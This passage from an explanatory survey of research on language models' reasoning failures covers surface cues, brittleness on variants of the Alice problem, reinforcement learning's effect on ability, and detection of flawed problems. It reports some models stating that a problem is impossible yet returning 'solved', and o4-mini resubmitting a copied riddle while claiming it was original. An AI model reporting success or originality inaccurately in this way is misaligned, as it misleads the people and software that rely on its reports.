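A model can also get the car wash question right by using a different shortcut, such as always recommending driving when in doubt. That shortcut gives the wrong answer for someone who is going there to buy a gift card. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore tested pairs of questions in which the hidden fact matters in only one.

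For seven open models, they measured the preference for walking at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres:

s(d) = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A model that took the car into account would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. Instead, each model's curve for the car wash had much the same shape as its curve for a trip to a coffee shop:

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

The shift δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across models, so the purpose of the trip made driving more likely, but distance still had a large effect. Six of the seven models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

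The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving, but mainly because its preference for walking was already weak. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only 0.9. A shift of −2.5 brings that to −1.6, or odds of about five to one in favour of driving. Li and colleagues measured these scores without letting the models write any steps, so the scores are for the first answer, which deliberation would have to correct.

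In a second test, ten models could reason as they normally do. The test used 100 pairs of everyday questions that human raters had approved. The questions in each pair differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp in a question about moving furniture. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose correctly when the hidden fact mattered. When the edit had removed that fact, it still acted as if the fact mattered in 18% of cases, compared with 31% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for the raters. Some of the models' success on such questions therefore comes from habitually picking the more cautious option. The raters' answers decided which pairs stayed in the test, so the comparison somewhat favors them.

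Despite that habit, the models still often failed on the original type of question, where something has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 got these right only 47% of the time.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested somewhat newer models on 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, surrounded by distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the task was impossible and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. More numbers made the models do worse. Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed, so the scores don't measure how often such mistakes happen in everyday use. None of these studies tested anything newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the best models of late 2026 may do better.

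### Likely events and familiar sentence patterns

A surface cue can also conflict with a sentence's grammar. In "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", the waiter delivers the mail, although that is usually the mailman's job. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) uses 360 sentences like this, with one to six nested clauses. Half describe likely events and half unlikely ones. The table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the easiest questions, those about who did what.

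| Nested clauses | Likely, no thinking | Unlikely, no thinking | Likely, with thinking | Unlikely, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without extended thinking, the gap between likely and unlikely events grew from 4 points to 38. As the grammar became harder to follow, Claude apparently relied more on what usually happens. Some of the gap may come from the verbs, which are different and often clumsier in the unlikely sentences, such as "trumpeted at".

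Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 people, with only three per sentence. Likely events helped them at some depths and hurt them at others, but the sample is too small to show whether people are less prone to this shortcut than models.

The cue can even be a sentence's grammatical pattern, regardless of its words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained an open model, OLMo 2, on facts from Wikipedia. They gave each kind of fact, such as which country a place is in, its own grammatical pattern. The largest version then completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern used for another kind. When they replaced words with their opposites but kept the usual pattern, the figure was still 93%.

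In one striking example, a model answered the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France", as if someone had asked where Paris is. This isn't typical, since the OLMo models gave the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time when random words filled the familiar pattern.

The evidence that ordinary training links wording patterns to subjects is weaker. When GPT-4o judged whether tweets were positive or negative, its accuracy fell from 69% to 36% if the wording followed a supposedly unfamiliar pattern. But Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as familiar if GPT-4o had already answered correctly with it. Any model sensitive to wording would do worse on patterns it had already failed with, whether or not training had linked them to a subject. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o results speculative, and they didn't test reasoning models.

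### What deliberation does to a cue

Claude's 38-point gap on the most deeply nested sentences shrank to 3 points with extended thinking. The models' written reasoning shows how this can happen. In one sentence, the grammar implies that a teacher read a mailman his rights. Claude worked through the clauses one by one and answered correctly in 601 tokens. DeepSeek's R1 also answered correctly, but only after 3,498 tokens of circular reasoning.

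Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that nobody in the sentence read the mailman his rights. Asked what a bicycle did in another sentence, it answered "cycled around", though the grammatically correct answer was "orbited". In its written reasoning, it justified following the surface cue rather than the grammar by saying that "cycled around" made sense for a bicycle.

The same thing happened with the irrelevant clauses. o1-mini wrote that five kiwis were smaller than average and that it needed to subtract them, then answered 185. In a shopping problem, o1-preview had to add up current prices, but the question also mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. It calculated last year's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Both models carried out several dependent steps correctly, but one of those steps came from the irrelevant clause.

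Models sometimes notice the problem and still answer wrongly. One chatbot that Wu and colleagues quote called the car wash question "trickier than it sounds" but recommended walking, and gave mobility issues as the only reason to drive. On 44% of their questions, GLM-5.1 recognised that the task was impossible but went ahead anyway, compared with 13.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar failure in Claude Sonnet 4.6. When structured reasoning instructions were part of a longer prompt, 7 of the model's 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only 2 of those 7 recommended driving. With the same instructions alone, it recommended driving in all 100 attempts.

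A strong cue can also make most of a model's written reasoning irrelevant to its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates how much each written step changes a model's chance of reaching its final answer. When the prompt included a hint such as "An expert thinks the answer is B", most steps stopped making a difference. Conflicting cues seem to have the opposite effect. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), three models relied more on their written steps when a film review praised the story but criticised the acting, but removing a step still changed the answer only about a third of the time.

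Training a model to reason can itself create shortcuts. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with hints earned increasing reward, but failed when the hint was missing or wrong. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a meaningless tag appeared in training next to questions that called for a web search. When the tag was added to school arithmetic problems, unnecessary searches rose by 39 points. A similar tag for running code had almost no effect, so a cue in the training data doesn't always become a shortcut.

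The effects of more reasoning on these cues are mixed:

- On harder questions about the most deeply nested sentences, such as what the person someone had startled then did, thinking raised Claude's accuracy from 55.7% to 84.1% for likely events but only from 57.4% to 71.0% for unlikely ones. It opened a gap that hadn't been there before.
- On BrainBench, extended thinking added about 3 points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.
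- In Li and colleagues' paired test, an instruction to think step by step changed the four models' scores by at most about one point, though some of them may already have been reasoning by default.
- In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on simple counting questions with five distractors fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer.

Thinking seems to help most when a problem comes with a procedure that leads to the answer even if the surface cue points elsewhere. In a sentence with nested clauses, for example, a reader can pair each verb with its noun, starting from the innermost clause. The car wash question has no such procedure, and a model can compare walking and driving at length without considering that the car has to be at the car wash.

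Proponents of the deliberation hypothesis would count suppressing a cue as part of deliberation. Such suppression is close to what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling and to the inhibitory control that Song and colleagues discuss. On this view, the surface-cue and frequency explanations are equally compatible with the hypothesis.

But a model can also avoid the cue's answer without deliberating. BERT improved after training on counterexamples, GPT-OSS-120B answered that one should drive because it had little bias toward walking, and Llama recovered when Qu and Gomes strengthened some of its attention heads. None of these results required the model to detect an error in its first answer. An experiment that demonstrates deliberation has to show that the model would otherwise have given the cue's answer and that its own reasoning prevented this. Claude's answers to the simplest questions about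 nested sentences come closest, because Claude strongly favoured likely events without thinking and almost stopped doing so when it used thinking.

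## Is the ability missing, or does the model use it unreliably?

Some failures disappear when researchers change only the instructions. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (The Economist, June 2022) describes nonsensical questions that Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3. When they asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it answered 13 October 2017, and when they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit.

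Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, GPT-3 didn't know that it didn't know what it was talking about. He thought it had no concepts, only an enormous amount of absorbed text, and that it babbled because nobody had written about moving Egypt across a bridge. His account combines the frequency explanation with part of the deliberation hypothesis, since GPT-3 also failed to notice that its answer was nonsense.

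### Permission to reject a question

LessWrong forum user rictic replied with a new prompt, which the programmer Simon Willison (2022) shared in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. The prompt instructed GPT-3 to answer questions about things that had actually happened and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions. With this prompt, GPT-3 rejected many nonsense questions. In one transcript in the comments on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, it answered "yo be real" to a question about when the first undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa was built, and correctly dated the telephone to 1876.

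The weights hadn't changed, so GPT-3 must already have had some ability to recognise nonsense. One commenter compared GPT-3 to a student who bluffs in an exam because the teacher presumably expects an answer. If Hofstadter and Bender asked all their questions in one session, each invented answer became part of the prompt for the next question, which made further invention more likely. Their question about the record for walking across the English Channel also had a real answer, as a commenter pointed out that an asylum seeker had walked through the tunnel in about 11 hours.

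But GPT-3 also used "yo be real" for sensible questions, such as who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were and what a long decimal times six is. Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. To test this, he allowed a third answer, "I don't know", and added three examples to the prompt. GPT-3 dismissed as nonsense a question about whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand, and it answered "I don't know" when asked whether Homer quoted the Sermon on the Mount in the Iliad. It gave a definite answer to seven questions and got five right. Davis judged that it distinguished the three categories better than chance but not reliably, and he warned that his sample was very small.

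Sampling settings also affected the answers. One commenter had GPT-3 generate 20 answers to each question and kept the most probable one. Most of the answers kept were correct or stated that no record existed, though GPT-3 now replied "yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla.

The new prompt also made the task easier, as another commenter showed with Bayes' rule:

odds of nonsense after reading the question = odds before reading it × strength of the evidence

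Suppose one question in 10,000 is normally nonsense. To reach 80% confidence (odds of 4 to 1) that a question is nonsense, a model needs evidence favouring nonsense by about 40,000 to 1. If the prompt includes a warning about nonsense questions, the model might start from a probability of one in three, and evidence of 8 to 1 is enough. An odd pairing of words, such as "Obama" with "prime number", might provide evidence of 8 to 1, but hardly 40,000 to 1. The starting odds are the commenter's guesses, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. GPT-3's ability to detect nonsense was weak but sufficient once it had a warning, whereas a person can reject the question about Egypt without one.

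Commenters later reported that ChatGPT, which came out that November, answered Hofstadter's questions correctly without a special prompt. Hofstadter changed his mind about such systems in 2023. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes him as saying he would never have thought that deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. A commenter replied that signals no longer travel in only one direction once a model generates text, because its output becomes part of its input.

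### When does a model have an ability?

People can know how to do something and still get it wrong. Someone who can add may make mistakes when tired, and linguists have long distinguished what speakers know about their language (competence) from what they say on a given occasion (performance). In AI, getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation. This can be done with a better prompt, a different setting or a small amount of training. For example, changing a setting to keep GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves in ARC-AGI-3 was a form of elicitation.

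It is hard to tell whether help brings out an ability the model already has or supplies a missing one. A prompt that contains the answer clearly supplies the ability, but three worked examples might do either. A useful check is whether the improvement carries over to closely related problems that the help didn't cover.

Repeated attempts at the same problem give two further measures. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then over k attempts

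P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(all right) = pᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a model has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, its pass@k over four attempts is 99.99% and its pass^k is 66%. By pass@k, the model almost certainly has the ability, but it fails at least one of the four attempts about a third of the time. Most published scores are for a single attempt, so they don't show this difference.

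### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Alice has four brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? He has three, because Alice is also his sister. If Alice has M sisters, each of her brothers has M + 1.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues first released this problem in May 2024. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), they gave dozens of models four versions of it that differ only in their small numbers, and collected at least 30 answers to each. Most models were right less than 40% of the time. The best were GPT-4o with 59%, Claude 3 Opus with 51% and GPT-4 with 48%.

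These averages hide how brittle GPT-4 was. It was almost always right on one version of the problem and almost always wrong on another, equally difficult version. These large swings remained whether GPT-4 was told to think carefully, told to answer with only a number, or given neither instruction.

Nezhurina and colleagues then changed only the final question, asking how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed almost completely on the original now did well, and most of the swings disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative because its answer is also M + 1. The models could read the numbers, count Alice as a girl and add one, but they often failed to look at the family from the brother's side.

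This supports the unreliable-ability explanation, but not its simplest form, in which a model's performance varies at random. In that case, right and wrong answers to the same prompt should be mixed, and the most common answer might often be right. On the harder versions, the most common answer was wrong, so a majority vote wouldn't have helped. Whether a stronger model like GPT-4 succeeded depended on which numbers the prompt contained. Nobody has explained why some numbers worked better than others, so frequency in training and surface cues remain possible causes.

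Changing a prompt's layout can affect a model's accuracy as much as changing its numbers. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only formatting details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. These changes shifted the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the Alice problem, got nearly all four versions right, including when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a new version that mentioned both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that its training data included the original problem. To see whether this could produce the same pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the problem. Llama's accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions, but stayed poor on the version with both names. By the check suggested earlier, the training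 taught Llama one template rather than bringing out a general ability, though this doesn't prove that the same happened to Claude.

### Do reasoning models fix it?

Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on newer problems to limit the risk of leaks. One of them, "AIW Friends", replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends and has six versions. The table compares the results with scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

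| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones. On average across three of the newer problems, the largest ordinary models scored well below 20%, while most of the larger reasoning models scored 30% to 60%. But most of the reasoning models' scores still varied widely between versions of the same problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% and varied only slightly, although outsiders can't check whether their training included similar problems.

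s1.1-32B solved 70% of the friends problems and the distilled Qwen model solved almost none, a difference that is hard to explain as a missing ability. Both models have 32 billion parameters, come from the Qwen 2.5 family and were trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's models, a method called distillation. The distilled Qwen model even did better at competition mathematics. Since s1.1-32B solved most of the friends problems, a model of that size must be capable of whatever they require. The difference probably comes from the examples used in the final training, but the study didn't test this.

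These results are evidence against the simplest version of the deliberation hypothesis, that a model only has to start working in steps to answer correctly. DeepSeek-R1 writes out steps before every answer and still got about four in ten wrong. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems are all fairly similar, so the study can't show how widespread such swings are. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

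### An exam for easy questions

The best evidence about models of late 2026 comes from Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind released on 24 November. It measures how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions. For one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. For another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

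Kelly and colleagues collected failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions that tested the same skills. Each question had to be simple and relatable, and a failure had to look absurd. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had to get each question wrong at least once in four attempts. Because of this selection, the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

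The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of single answers right, and they were right at least once in every family of four questions. But they got all four questions right in all four attempts for only 85.8% of families on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some smaller models did far worse, and one of them reached only 18.6%.

Are these occasional slips that could happen on any question? Each family requires 16 right answers in a row. If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get through

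0.98¹⁶ ≈ 72%

of the families. At 96% accuracy, the figure would be 52%. The real scores are well above this range, so the errors must cluster in particular questions.

Suppose instead that a model always fails on 2% of the questions and never on the rest. Repeating a question then makes no difference, and only the four variants count:

0.98⁴ ≈ 92%

At 96%, this gives 85%. The actual range, 80.5% to 92.4%, is much closer to these figures than to those for independent slips. Other mixtures of errors could produce similar scores, and some questions surely get both right and wrong answers. Still, much of what looks like unreliability seems to depend on the exact question, as it did with Alice's brother. A user who repeats a question may therefore get the same mistake, but may get the right answer after changing the question slightly.

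### When the information never gets in

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols. The gains on text questions fit a model that can deliberate but doesn't always do so enough. On visual questions, the models may never have extracted the information they needed, which would be a simpler explanation for the small gains than the lack of a deliberative process for visual problems.

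A typical model doesn't reason about a picture directly. Another part of the network first turns the picture into lists of numbers, called an encoding, and the model works from those. If the encoding is the same for a mug with steam as for a mug without it, no amount of reasoning can recover the difference. Information theory has a general rule for this. If X is the picture, Z its encoding and A an answer that depends on the picture only through the encoding, then

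I(X; A) ≤ I(X; Z)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Reasoning can make better use of what the encoding holds, but can't add to what it reveals about the picture. A model can get around the limit if it has a tool that enlarges part of the picture, because that produces a new encoding.

This explanation differs from all the others considered so far. A model could count four mugs as five even if it is able to count, the scene is common, no cue points to a wrong answer, and it checks every step of its reasoning. Misreading the board had a similar effect on some models in the Witness puzzles.

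A model can also lack information about text, because it receives tokens instead of letters. This is easier to overcome than missing information about a picture. A model can learn from its training text how each token is spelled, as GPT-4 largely had, but it can't learn from that text how many mugs are steaming in a picture it has never seen. Once it knows the spelling, it can write a word out letter by letter, so that each letter becomes its own token, and then count them. Written steps therefore help with letter counting, which fits o1's success at it.

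Tokenisation therefore explains fewer failures than people often assume. It can't explain the swings on the Alice problem, since models did well on control questions with the same kinds of names and numbers. It also can't explain mistakes about whole words, such as recommending a walk to the car wash.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The same question applies to reasoning models. Developers usually start from a base model, which has only been pretrained. Reinforcement learning may then teach the model to reason, or it may make the model more likely to use a kind of reasoning it had already learned from its pretraining text.

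*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained this way on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

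A made-up example with two problems shows how a model can get better on average and still lose some of its range:

| | Solves A per attempt | Solves B per attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Training rewards whatever works, so a method that often works on problem A gets most of the rewards, and the less common method that solves problem B becomes even rarer. After training, a user who asks once is much more likely to get a right answer, but a user who can make 256 attempts and recognise a right answer is less likely to find one than before.

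A model given many attempts may also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained version. The 2024 AIME supplied far fewer cases, and the base model had valid reasoning for five of the six clear ones. The pattern also held for programs, which are harder to guess than numbers.

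Researchers conclude that the training they studied made models reason well more often but didn't teach them new kinds of reasoning. With distillation, however, a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning could solve problems that its base model couldn't solve even with many attempts.

### A few words make much of the difference

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the exact places where training makes a difference. Reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The researchers generated text with the base model, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's token. They did this at only about 4% of positions, and accuracy rose to 18.4%, about nine tenths of the gain from training.

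The trained model began its solutions with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin with that word and then continue on its own, its score rose to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. The word probably helped because, in the training text, it tends to come before someone thinking a problem through. Without it, the base model often began calculating immediately.

The later choices mattered more, adding another 5.2 percentage points. The trained model used "Wait" almost 20 times as often as the base model, but the researchers couldn't reproduce the gain by inserting words like it according to fixed rules. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same positions gave only 14.7%. In one example, the base model counted the solutions to an equation in two groups and missed that the groups overlapped. With the borrowed tokens, it checked for the overlap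 and got the right answer.

So the base model could do most of the work, including checks, but often didn't run them at the right moment. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They tried to reproduce a reasoning model's performance by steering its base model towards particular kinds of reasoning step at suitable moments. How well this worked depended heavily on how the reasoning model was trained. They conclude that models learn fundamentally different things from reinforcement learning than from distillation, which fits what Yue and colleagues found.

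This is good evidence that pretraining already supplies pieces of deliberation and that models fail partly because they don't use them when needed. But the 4% figure understates the difference. The solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model made about 250 decisions in each, and it had to read everything written so far to make them. Knowing when to check is a large part of deliberation, so a model that needs another model to make those decisions still lacks much of the ability.

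### Replies and a problem with counting attempts

Later work argues that reinforcement learning can add to what a model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve in many attempts. A teacher then guides the model on these problems, and reinforcement learning consolidates what the model has learned. The method raised the accuracy of base models from Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek, both on a single attempt and within 256 attempts. However, the guidance brings in reasoning from outside the model, much as distillation does, so the result is consistent with the view that reinforcement learning alone mostly selects from what the model can already do.

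*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reviews several other replies that don't rely on a teacher. In one study, the trained models outperformed their base models when the researchers counted an attempt as right only if its reasoning was also right. In another, unusually long training uncovered strategies that the base model couldn't reach. However, the review also cites a result in which, under suitable conditions, reasoning improved even when the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any such gain must come from something the model already had.

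The dispute also depends on how many attempts should count. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so with enough attempts a base model would produce any proof at all. Yue and colleagues recognise this and use numbers of attempts that are practical today. On short problems, that is a reasonable way to define ability. On long ones, the distinction between adding an ability and making it more reliable starts to break down. Suppose a solution requires 100 right decisions, and a base model makes each with probability 1/2. Its chance of finding the solution is

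(1/2)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 10³⁰

If training raises the probability of a correct decision to 99%, the chance of getting every decision right rises to 37%. The model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, although training has added no new kind of step. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, since nobody could get one from a base model in a thousand attempts. Greater reliability at each step can therefore explain some of what looks like a new ability.

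According to one study in the same review, models trained by reinforcement learning can solve tasks that recombine skills they have learned, but remain weak on tasks that require transforming those skills into something new. A model that has become more reliable at its usual steps should therefore do well on tasks that recombine them, even if the prompt looks unfamiliar. It can still fail tasks that require something new, because none of the steps it knows may fit.

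## Can a model tell when a problem does not fit what it knows?

A model whose usual steps don't fit a problem can still avoid a wrong answer if it notices the mismatch. A long chain of thought doesn't guarantee this, because a model can carry out many correct steps without checking whether its approach applies. Suppose a model has to find the side lengths of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and an area of 40. It can write a + b = 10 and ab = 40, then apply the quadratic formula correctly. But no such rectangle exists, since the largest area with that perimeter is 25. To discover this from the formula, the model has to consider what the square root of a negative number means for a rectangle. GPT-3 made no such check when it gave a date for Egypt being transported across the Golden Gate Bridge, and neither did the models that played new ARC-AGI-3 games by the rules of Tetris.

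### Problems with no right answer

*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of monitoring with 99 flawed mathematics problems. Mathematicians submitted them for a collection of hard new problems, but reviewers rejected them because the problems were self-contradictory, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw. The table compares some of the results with scores on 340 sound research-level problems from the same project.

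| Model | Sound problems solved | Flawed problems flagged | Flagged at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3% | 43.8% | 60.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

On an average attempt, every one of the eleven models flagged fewer than half of the flawed problems. Being good at mathematics didn't help much. Z.ai's GLM-5 flagged the most flaws but solved fewer than a third as many sound problems as Gemini 3 Pro. More computation didn't reliably help either. When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned harder and had room to write five times as much, the share of sound problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, but Son and colleagues found no similar trend for the flawed problems.

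The last column suggests that some of these failures are lapses. If GLM-5 had the same 49.5% chance of flagging every problem on every attempt, it would flag 87% of the problems at least once in three attempts. If it always flagged the same problems, the figure would stay at 49.5%. The actual figure, 73.7%, is in between, so GLM-5 noticed many of the flaws on some attempts and missed them on others.

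Nobody gave the flawed problems to people for comparison, and the flaws may be hard to spot, since the mathematicians who wrote the problems presumably missed them. Son and colleagues also didn't pair each flawed problem with a sound version, so a model that tends to suspect every problem would have an advantage.

### Stating the flaw and answering anyway

A test from October 2026 includes that control and covers newer models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a sound version and one in which a changed value or assumption made the situation physically impossible. The prompt didn't mention flaws, but every reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve".

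GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 and Claude Sonnet 5 only 3. The best models of late 2026 can therefore detect impossible problems without a warning, at least in the five types of mechanics problem that Yang and Wang used. As in the mathematics test, skill at solving problems did not reliably predict skill at rejecting impossible ones. On a separate set of 25 sound problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems, compared with Opus 4.8's 7. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 10 impossible problems, but this was a false success, as it also rejected 14 of the sound versions, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

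In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed version a gauge shows that end 2.84 mm lower than before loading. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and gave no numbers. Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved". Sonnet 5 cited the gauge as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Claude Haiku 4.5 based its calculation on the reading.

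Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 missed 12 impossible problems between them. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 of them answered a corrected problem. An engineer who reads the whole reply would see the correction, but software that reads only the status would not. These models noticed the flaws but failed to act on them. On 14 of the 30 impossible problems, Sonnet 5 instead ran a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

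### Repeating a mistake after explaining it

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested whether a model's criticism of its own work changes what it does next. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote new questions for the cognitive reflection test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and the models could not copy questions from existing tests. Three models graded the 256 questions, and 59 passed.

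The researchers told each model which of its questions had failed. The model explained why, wrote itself some advice and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed retries had the same kind of fault as before. A few kinds of fault were so common that about 75% would have matched even if the faults in the retries had been drawn at random from all those observed. The excess of 11 percentage points is real but modest.

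The advice itself seems to have contributed little. Models that simply tried again did about as well as models that followed their own keywords or step-by-step instructions, though written explanations may have helped slightly more. Reasoning models improved no more than the others. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from getting another attempt. Their graders agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

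One of the copied questions was the riddle about lilies that double every day. OpenAI's o4-mini submitted it after writing that it was widely shared but not part of the cognitive reflection test, though it is one of the test's best-known questions. On the retry, o4-mini wrote a justification for the choice and submitted the riddle again. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that models can list the test's questions when asked, so o4-mini could probably have checked its claim. It mentioned the rule against copying but did not apply it. The frequency explanation accounts for the choice of riddle, since a model asked for a trick question is likely to write a famous one.

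### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for the point at which an attempt goes wrong. At each token, they measured how evenly a model's probabilities were spread over the possible continuations, a measure of its uncertainty. They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be wrong, using these measurements from either the whole chain of thought or only an opening stretch of 128 to 2,048 tokens.

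Thoria and colleagues did this for 23 combinations of a model and a set of problems. In 14 of them, the opening part of the chain predicted failure better than the whole chain. They interpret this as early commitment, in which the model settles on a wrong path and the rest of the chain adds only noise. In the other 9, the prediction generally kept improving as the classifier saw more of the chain. They took this as lasting uncertainty, as if the model never settled.

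The difference affects which remedy works. Asking the same question several times can expose the problem in a model that stays uncertain throughout, because its answers will often differ. A model that settles on an answer early may repeat the same wrong answer each time and so look confident.

However, the evidence for two separate kinds of failure is weak. Most of the 14 cases of early commitment are not statistically significant on their own. Their average advantage was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and three of the nine cases of lasting uncertainty had differences too small to classify clearly. Averaging may also produce part of the pattern, because a long, confident calculation makes uncertainty at the start count for less, even if the model never committed to anything. There is stronger evidence that a model's own probabilities carry some information about whether it is about to fail.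 A classifier can use that information, but this doesn't show that the model does.

### How people and models check their work

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared written reasoning from models with recordings of people thinking aloud. The closest comparison uses 30 problems that both groups solved, with 1,346 human attempts and 450 by 15 open models. GPT-4.1 scored each attempt on 28 elements of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). The table gives length-adjusted average scores for three elements related to monitoring.

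| | People, right answer | People, wrong answer | Models, right answer | Models, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
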